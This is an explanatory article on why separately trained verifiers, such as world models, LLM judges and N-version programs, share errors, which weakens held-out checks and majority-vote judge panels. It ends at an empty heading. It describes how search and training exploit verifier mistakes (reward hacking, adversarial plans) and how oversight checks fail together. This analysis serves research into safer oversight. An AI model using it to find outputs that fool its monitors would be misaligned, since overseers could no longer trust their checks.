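# Correlated errors between separately trained models and the independence of held-out verifiers

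## Held-out verifiers and the argument for trusting them

Many AI systems pair a generator with a verifier. For example, a language model writes several answers to a question and a second model scores them, or a robot's planner drafts thousands of movements and a simulator predicts the outcome of each. The verifier makes mistakes, and training or searching against it tends to produce outputs that score well because of those mistakes. A common safeguard is to score the final output with a held-out verifier, a second model whose scores had no influence on that output. The second score adds less information if the two verifiers, though trained separately, make mistakes on the same cases.

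A generator proposes candidates, which can be answers, plans, programs or designs. A verifier is anything that scores candidates or accepts and rejects them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, describes a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. For example, the context might be a camera image and the instruction to open a drawer, and the candidate a recording of what the robot's arm then did. Some verifiers are large neural networks, while a proof checker takes only a few hundred lines of code, according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

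In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early paper on pairing a language model with a verifier, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a separate one to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They labelled a training solution correct whenever its final answer was right, so some solutions with faulty reasoning also got that label.

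A verifier makes a false accept when it passes a bad candidate. Wan and colleagues mention a model that scored a robot's failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The opposite error, rejecting a good candidate, wastes effort, but a false accept lets a bad plan through.

Selection means keeping the candidates that score highest on a verifier, by search, by filtering or by training. Its simplest form is best-of-n sampling, which *V-STaR* (2024) calls best-of-k. The generator writes n candidates, the verifier scores them all, and the system returns the top one. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions per problem. Suppose that each solution independently has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that the verifier badly overrates. Among 100 solutions, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong in this way, and its inflated score could put it first. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a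 long enough search would find solutions that fool the verifier.

Training is a slower kind of selection. A reward model is a verifier that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Developers then adjust a language model until its answers score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal "at best a proxy objective", which is why developers have to restrain the optimisation.

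A held-out verifier is one whose scores were used neither to train the generator nor to select its output; a verifier used for either purpose is a training verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "training verifier" and a "reference panel". A held-out verifier also differs from an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same job, typically from different random starting points, whose outputs a system averages or compares. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends ensembles for learned simulators because disagreement among the members shows where the simulator has too little data. But if a planner optimises the ensemble's average score, every member's score affects the selection, so none of them is held out.

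### Two world models and one set of logs

A world model is a learned program that predicts the results of an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between planning, where a search queries the model to compare possible actions, and evaluation, where the model is used to test behaviour that came from elsewhere.

Suppose a firm runs robots that carry crates through a warehouse. Its engineers train world model A on logs of camera images, commands and what happened next. They separately train world model B on the same logs, with a different random start and perhaps a different design. A planner searches for a way to bring a crate to the loading dock for which A predicts no collision or fall. The planner never queries B. The engineers then run the winning plan through B. If B also predicts no collision or fall, the robot carries out the plan.

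*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a standard planner that samples 9,000 action sequences to produce one plan. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and uses them to choose where to sample next. Some sequences have a low predicted cost because they are good, and others because the model underestimates their cost. The planner's ranking does not distinguish between the two. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) had described the same weakness in agents that learn inside a learned simulator, and said it occurred mostly in situations far from the simulator's training data.

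*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the weakness precisely. Two models of how the world responds to actions are exploitable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the first earns strictly more expected reward than the second under one model and strictly less under the other. If one model is A and the other is the real warehouse, exploitability means that A ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on a large enough set of policies, unless the two models agree on the whole ranking or one of them values all policies equally. The proof also applies to B, so B ranks some policies wrongly too. The case for checking in B depends on whether a search in A will find those same policies, which the theorem leaves open.

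Google DeepMind already uses a world model in roughly the role of B. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted a video-generating model to predict what a robot's cameras would record, and used it to look for unsafe behaviour in robot policies. The team did this because testing safety on real hardware is often infeasible, since it means putting knives and broken glass near a robot that may mishandle them.

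### What a proof about a plan is worth

World models matter even more to people who want guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-stakes systems should supply a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier (in a narrower sense than the one used here). The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Even a flawless proof that the robot never drives off the dock in A applies to the real dock only as far as A is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for world models that people can inspect and trust. On their six-level scale, trained black-box simulators such as A and B are at level 1, one step above having no world model.

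They also give a rule for discounting a proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe over those steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, that is about 90%. But the error rate has to hold along the plan in question. A search in A favours steps where A is too optimistic, so an error rate measured on everyday driving may be far too low for the plan it selects.

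*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned world models that can also be formally analysed. If that programme succeeds, it will be easier to prove things about learned models, and it will matter more whether the models are right. Testing the plan in a second model looks like an easy way to check.

### The argument

The case for the held-out check rarely appears in full. Written out for the warehouse, it has three premises.

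1. Separation. Selection acted only through the training verifier. The planner used A's predictions and none of B's, so B's particular mistakes had no way to shape the plan.
2. Independence. Once the truth about a plan is fixed, the two verifiers' errors are unrelated. Among bad plans of a given kind, those that A passes are no likelier than the others to pass B.
3. Stability. B errs on the kind of plan that selection turns up as rarely as it errs on ordinary plans.

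These premises imply that a pass from B is as reliable as B's ordinary false-accept rate suggests. If B wrongly passes 5% of ordinary bad plans, it will also wrongly pass 5% of the bad plans that win the search in A.

The argument usually comes with a calculation that is even more optimistic. Suppose that each model wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans. Of 10,000 bad plans, A accepts 500. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B accepts 5% of those 500, so 25 plans, or one in 400, get through both. A third independent model would reduce this to one in 8,000. Dalrymple and colleagues state the general rule: two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², provided that the failures are independent. Their examples are a car that detects objects by laser, camera and radar, and a set of different models that screen a chatbot's input for attacks.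 However, the one-in-400 rate applies to a bad plan chosen at random. If a bad plan was selected by a search using A, it already has A's approval, so its chance of getting through both models is B's 5%.

Independence and stability are easily confused. Independence concerns which bad plans each model gets wrong among plans of the same kind, while stability concerns whether B's error rate stays the same when the kind of plan changes. B's error rate would be stable if a search only selected from everyday plans, but a search also constructs plans that nobody has tried, and B's record on everyday plans may not predict how often it gets those wrong.

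### Why it persuades, and how each premise can fail alone

The argument is appealing partly because it is familiar. People who train models learn to keep a test set separate from the training data, and engineers have long used the same multiplication of failure rates to justify adding backup parts. Using B as a check also requires no new logs or time on the robot.

Holding a verifier out of training does help, and the Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the clearest case for it. Imagine 100 ideas for training an AI, of which 10 would produce a system with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of the good systems and fails 90% of the bad ones. If developers train against the test, the post argues, bad systems will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing system is good will stay near 10%. If they save the test for the end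 and discard the systems that fail, 9 good systems and 9 bad ones pass, so the chance rises to 50%. A note to the post adds that several decent and independent tests could be as good as one excellent test. A second, independent test of the same quality would pass about 8 of the 9 remaining good systems and 1 of the 9 bad ones, raising the chance to 90%.

A false-accept rate is the share of bad candidates that pass, which can differ from the share of passing candidates that are bad. In the example, the test's false-accept rate is 10%, but half of the systems that pass are bad because nine in ten were bad to begin with. Likewise, if B has a false-accept rate of 5%, it passes 5% of bad winners. To work out how many of the passing plans are bad, the engineers also need to know how often the planner produces bad winners. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*,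 accepts that some measures are best held in reserve but argues that others do more good inside the training objective, so holding those out gives up that benefit.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. Separation can fail even when neither model is unusual. For example, B rejects the winning plan, the engineers change the planner's settings, B rejects the next plan, and after a dozen rounds one passes. B's scores now influence the search, though slowly and through the engineers' choices, so B has become a second training verifier. The post on misalignment detectors acknowledges that ordinary practice is closer to this than its calculation assumes, because developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, while the calculation treats each attempt as a fresh random draw.

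Independence would fail if, for example, a faulty sensor logged the edge of the loading dock half a metre further out than it is. The logs hold thousands of routes past the dock, and B wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, its usual rate. But that 5% consists of the routes that run over the edge, and A passes them too. The search returns only plans that A passes, so every bad plan it returns also passes B, however carefully the engineers kept B away from the planner. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system under test, and that shared data and representations create common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables several safeguards at once. Software engineers ran into something similar when separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs.

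Stability fails in another way. The search may find a plan unlike anything in the logs, such as one in which the robot reverses down a ramp at full speed with the crate held out to one side. A and B extrapolate in different ways, so their errors may well be unrelated, but B might now pass 40% of bad plans where it used to pass 5%. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes how this happens with a single model. The model's predictions are good near its training data and get worse further away, and once the errors are large, the planner picks the actions that the model overrates most. B learned from the same logs as A, so a plan far from A's data is also far from B's.

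In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues propose scoring a robot's behaviour once with its training verifier and once with a panel that the policy never saw. They write that a policy that has merely learned to satisfy its training verifier will fail the panel. That prediction requires independence and stability. Earlier in the paper, they distinguish two kinds of verifier. When a verifier judges candidates from ordinary sources, its average accuracy is a fair guide. When a search works against the verifier, one small region of wrong scores can ruin the result. A held-out verifier fits neither description, because the candidates it judges come from a search, but that search didn't work against it.

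A developer can achieve separation by keeping B's scores from everyone who works on the planner. Independence and stability are properties of the models that have to be measured. Engineers can estimate independence by running A and B on ordinary plans with known outcomes and counting how often both fail on the same plan. To measure stability, they would need the true outcomes of plans produced by the search, so they would have to run those plans on the robot, with the expense and danger that B was meant to avoid.

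## What it means for two verifiers to be independent

An engineer who calls world model B independent of world model A could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the two models came from separate training runs and neither learned from the other's output. A stronger claim is that the independence premise holds for ordinary candidates, such as the plans that the robots follow on a normal day. The strongest claim is that B passes no larger a share of the bad plans that win a search in A than of ordinary bad plans. A held-out check needs the strongest claim, which does not follow from either of the others.

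Separately trained models can still make related errors on ordinary plans. Two teams that never speak to each other would both train models with the error from the faulty dock sensor, because they use the same logs.

Unrelated errors on ordinary plans also do not guarantee that B will catch the bad plans that a search in A finds. Suppose that A and B each pass 5% of ordinary bad plans and that both pass 0.25%, as expected if their errors are independent. The warehouse also has a glass partition that the cameras barely register, and both models predict that a robot can drive through it. Only one ordinary bad plan in 100,000 heads for the glass, so the partition raises the joint rate from 0.25% to 0.251%, which no realistic test would detect. But the shortest route to the dock runs through the glass, so a search in A for short routes finds that route every time, and B passes it too.

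### Conditional independence and agreement

The claim about ordinary candidates has an exact form. Let T be the truth about a candidate, either good or bad. The verdicts of A and B are conditionally independent if, for each value of T,

P(A and B both accept | T) = P(A accepts | T) × P(B accepts | T).

For bad candidates, this is the same as P(B accepts | bad, A accepts) = P(B accepts | bad). If we already know a candidate is bad, learning that A accepted it doesn't change the probability that B accepts it.

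The formula cannot test independence on the results of a search in A. The search returns only plans that A accepts, so among its results P(A accepts | bad) is 1, and the equation holds whatever B does. The strongest claim therefore compares B's acceptance rate on the bad plans the search returns with its rate on ordinary bad plans.

Conditioning on the truth matters because accurate verifiers agree most of the time just by being right. Suppose that half of all plans are good and that each verifier judges 95% of plans correctly, good and bad alike. If their errors are conditionally independent, both are right on 90.25% of plans and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Two verifiers that tossed coins would agree on 50%. The extra agreement comes entirely from the verifiers' accuracy, so it is not evidence of shared errors.

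Engineers can use the agreement rate between two verifiers to work out how often both are wrong only if they know each verifier's error rate. Two verifiers with 5% error rates would agree on 90% of plans if they never erred on the same plan, and on 100% if they always did. If engineers measured 97% agreement, they could work out that both verifiers were wrong on 3.5% of plans, which is 14 times what independence predicts. But they need true outcomes to measure the error rates.

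Some software engineers proposed testing safety-critical programs by writing two versions, running both on a huge number of inputs, and treating an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. This avoids having to work out the right answers, but it misses every case in which both versions make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of shared errors in the 1980s, while studying N-version programming. In this technique, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side and the system takes a vote on their outputs, so that a mistake in one version does no harm. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, so that their failure rates multiply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*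 (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the technique again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption statistically. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each version because a common set might have removed mistakes that the versions shared.

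Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The versions were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would have had more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

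Some versions' failures overlapped almost completely. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that both zero and 180 degrees indicate a line. In each case the programmers had misunderstood the same mathematics, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.

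### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. In their view, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a six-page specification left too little room for the versions to differ. They also cited a UCLA study of six versions written in six programming languages. Testers had removed 82 faults before the versions were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

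In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that poor quality was unlikely to explain the correlated failures, since their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. Their specification was short because they had removed all advice on how to write the program. They thought the 64-page UCLA specification had made its versions more alike by prescribing algorithms and intermediate results.

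Their best argument was that the UCLA study counted identical faults, but a vote fails when versions fail on the same input, whatever the cause. Many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's data came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the program. The same can happen with verifiers. World model A might treat the glass partition as empty space, while B detects the glass but overestimates how quickly the robot can brake. The flaws are unrelated, but both models would pass a plan that sends the robot towards the glass at full speed.

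Knight and Leveson also reported that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, had since collected the same kind of data on 20 versions from four universities and had also rejected independence. That makes it hard to dismiss the first result as an accident of one classroom. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, as the critics argued, but they had not tested this experimentally. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the program they studied.

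In their data, a vote among three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, far less than the 0.07% for a single version, and they did not claim that extra versions were useless. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs.

### Why isolated teams fail together

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by even perfectly isolated teams should be expected to fail together. They treat each new version as a random draw from the population of all programs that a given way of working might produce. The chance that a program drawn this way fails on input x, written d(x), measures how hard x is for programs of this kind.

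Two isolated teams make two independent draws, so the chance that both versions fail on a particular input x is d(x) × d(x), or d(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of d(x)² over the inputs that the programs meet in use. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

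For example, suppose the failure probability d is 0.19 on a hard 10% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028. If the two verifiers failed independently, they would both fail on 0.028² of inputs, or about 0.00078. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.19² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0037 of inputs, about 4.7 times as many.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the excess in *Modelling software design diversity*. When one version fails on an unknown input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In the example, 68% of a version's failures fall on the hard inputs. The second version has a 2.8% chance of failing on a random input, and a 13% chance on an input where the first has failed.

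The model applies to verifiers if x is a bad candidate and d(x) is the chance that a verifier built by a given recipe would accept it. Two world models with the same design and logs but different random starts are two draws from one population. Even if their training runs don't influence each other, both will accept the same bad plan more often than the product of their separate false-acceptance rates, because some bad plans are harder to recognise than others.

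Making the verifiers more accurate doesn't necessarily make them more independent. Suppose better training removes all errors except on the hardest 1% of candidates, where d is still 0.19. The mean error rate falls to 0.0019 and the joint rate to 0.00036, but the joint rate is now 100 times what it would be if the verifiers erred independently, because all the remaining errors fall on the same 1% of candidates. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low rate of joint failure doesn't show independence, which depends on how unevenly the failures are distributed.

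They also worked out how this affects a majority vote. In one of their examples, a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of the population to fail. To get the failure rate below one in a billion, the vote would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under their model. On any input that causes more than half of the population to fail, adding voters makes the vote more likely to go wrong.

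These results are averages over all the pairs that could have been built. A particular pair may fail together more or less often than the average, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two specific versions can even fail on entirely different inputs. The formula gives engineers a reason to expect correlated errors, but they still have to measure how often A and B fail together.

### Versions built by different methods

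Two teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. If the first version comes from a method with difficulty d₁ and the second from a method with difficulty d₂, then

P(both fail) = (mean of d₁) × (mean of d₂) + covariance of d₁ and d₂.

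Covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and then the two versions do better than independent ones.

Suppose the second method in the earlier example has its own hard 10% of inputs, none of which is hard for the first. Each method still fails on 2.8% of inputs, but the joint failure rate drops from 0.0037 to 0.00046, below the 0.00078 that independence predicts. This is a reason to give a held-out verifier a different method, not just a different random start. A second world model that uses laser distance readings instead of camera images might handle the glass partition easily.

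The second method also has to be good. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a pair built by two very different methods can fail together more often than a pair built by one method, if the added method is poor enough. They also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in a second experiment, which had deliberately planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

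The covariance therefore has to be measured, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate testing can establish. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. For two world models, that means 4,600 bad plans with known outcomes, each rejected by at least one model. Establishing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many plans. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates demanded of life-critical software, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

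### Whether shared difficulty counts as dependence

One could object that Eckhardt and Lee's result isn't about dependence, because neither team influenced the other and their versions fail independently on any given input. Two students in separate rooms can both get the hardest exam question wrong without copying. On this view, a fair test would compare two verifiers on bad candidates of equal difficulty and count as dependence only the joint errors that difficulty doesn't explain.

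That comparison helps identify the cause of joint errors. If the excess disappears among equally hard candidates, the cause is the overall method used to build the models, and another model built the same way will share the problem. If the excess remains, something more specific connects the two models, perhaps that one was trained on labels the other produced.

As a definition of independence, though, this is too permissive, because independence becomes easier to satisfy the more one holds fixed. If one holds the exact candidate fixed, a deterministic verifier has only one possible verdict, so there is no random variation to correlate with another verifier's. Even two copies of the same model would then count as independent. The faulty dock sensor raises a similar problem. Every model trained on those logs is likely to approve routes over the edge, so d(x) is close to 1 for those routes.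 A definition that holds difficulty fixed would therefore not count one of the clearest cases of shared error as dependence.

What to hold fixed depends on what the person using the check knows. The warehouse engineer has a plan that A passed, and she wants to know how likely B is to pass it too if it is bad. She does not know the plan's difficulty. To estimate it, she would have to train many models by the same recipe, run the plan through all of them, and know whether the plan was bad. In the example with a mean error rate of 2.8%, the probability she wants is 13%. The danger to the robot is the same whether the models err together because the case is hard or because they share a corrupted log.

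With the same figures, even mild selection weakens the check. Suppose the planner doesn't search and just keeps every ordinary plan that A accepts. Hard cases make up 10% of the bad plans that reach A but 68% of those it accepts. Most of the bad plans that reach B are therefore the kind B is worst at recognising, even though the planner has never had access to B and the two models have never had any contact.

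## Mistakes shared by language models from different developers

Language models are the easiest verifiers to test for shared mistakes, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions and researchers can compare their results answer by answer. Rival companies built these models, mostly without sharing data or methods. If separate development were enough to make their errors independent, the comparisons should show independent errors. The questions were not chosen by a search, so the results bear on the independence premise but provide little evidence about stability.

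### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a large exam in academic subjects. For the third, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand.

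The exam comparison included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option. Leaving out the other questions keeps accurate models from looking alike just because both answer correctly. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the real pairs matched 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts the random rate at 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of Helm pairs exceeded the random rate.

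Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them, but a match that close looks more like a common origin than a coincidence. If the models do share an origin, they lack even separate training, the weakest kind of independence, and a customer who bought both to get two opinions didn't get independent ones.

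They also ran a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its matching rate with the other features held fixed. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. The coefficients imply that two models on Helm that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

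In a final experiment, one model's answers served as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. When a judge and a model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer correct, which is a false accept. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

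### Judges that resemble what they judge

The matching rate says nothing about how often two models miss the same question in the first place. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues devised to compare image classifiers with people, covers that. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

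c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is

kappa = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 when the models' errors overlap only by chance and 1 when they miss exactly the same questions.

If two models are each 90% accurate and match in correctness on 90% of questions, then both are right on 85%, both are wrong on 5%, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. Independent models with the same accuracy would match on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Half of each model's errors fall on questions that the other also misses, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

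Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two gaps in this measure. It treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect 1. It also ignores confidence, so a model that puts 51% on an option and one that puts 49% on it can look like opposites. Their own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, keeps the formula for kappa but redefines its two parts. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, then

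c_obs = the average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(o) × p₂(o),

which is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1 / (number of options − 1),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

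In the example, suppose each question has four options and both models are always fully confident. CAPA is 0.46 if they pick the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, and 0.20 if they never do. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has just one way to be wrong about a candidate, and CAPA then equals error consistency. The matching rate that Kim and colleagues used would be 100% for any two such verifiers, so it is not useful for comparing them.

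Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models like themselves, using CAPA to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 of the same questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

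Across all pairs, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Some of that is deserved, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and statistically significant for all nine judges. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation could still reflect quality. But that wouldn't easily explain why a judge ranked a model above another that was ten points more accurate.

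A held-out verifier can share the generator's mistakes as well as the training verifier's, a problem the warehouse example left out. If a language model writes a wrong answer because its training data contained a falsehood, a judge that learned the same falsehood will accept the answer, even if nobody used a verifier to select it.

To see how similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

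### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers who distrust a single model as a judge often ask several models the same question and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the extra judges add. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they picked the more likely of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

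Kohli's measure of shared error is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists in which 1 marks an error and 0 a correct answer. With error rates e₁ and e₂,

phi = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

For the two models that are 90% accurate, phi is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44, which equals kappa because the models have the same accuracy. To measure shared mistakes, phi has to be calculated from errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 for a pool of 13 judges, but those are correlations between the judges' scores, which also rise and fall together when the judges are right.

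From the average phi of a panel, Kohli works out its effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi),

where k is the number of judges. The average of several judges' errors varies less from item to item than one judge's errors do, but the reduction is smaller if the judges err together. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount. Two judges with a phi of 0.44 are worth 2 / 1.44, or about 1.4 votes. As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1 divided by the mean phi, so no number of such judges could be worth more than 2.3.

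On the main dataset, the mean phi was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

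In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the two models came from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean phi to 0.46.

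### Whether better counting helps

Kohli found that more complex ways of combining the judges' votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error rates as the real ones, and their majority was right 94% of the time on the main dataset, 22 percentage points above the real panel. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight, as well as the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which set weights from the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

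Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make judges worth about 2.2 votes worth three. That may be true of weighted votes, but Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that other rules can do much better in principle. In their simplest case, each judge says yes half the time whether the candidate is good or bad. The judges tend to vote as a bloc on good candidates, sometimes mostly yes and sometimes mostly no, and split about evenly on bad ones. A method that assumes independence cannot use these votes to tell good candidates from bad, however many judges there are, but a rule based only on the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. In a second theorem, every judge is individually better than chance, yet methods that assume independence still err at a constant rate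 as the panel grows, because they treat a bloc of mistaken votes as strong evidence.

Using such a rule requires knowing how the judges' dependence differs between good and bad candidates. Balasubramanian and colleagues report improvements over the standard methods on three real tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built one filter that discounts agreement among correlated judges and another that discounts a group of judges with a common weakness. Across eight datasets of factual claims, neither filter was more precise overall than a simple majority vote.

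A panel of judges can outperform each of its members even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for products in online shops, estimated that 21 judges (some of them the same model with a different prompt) were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every one of its members. Whether a panel does this depends partly on how much its judges differ in accuracy. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested every group of three from 15 models and found that on MMLU-Pro the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

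### Newer models

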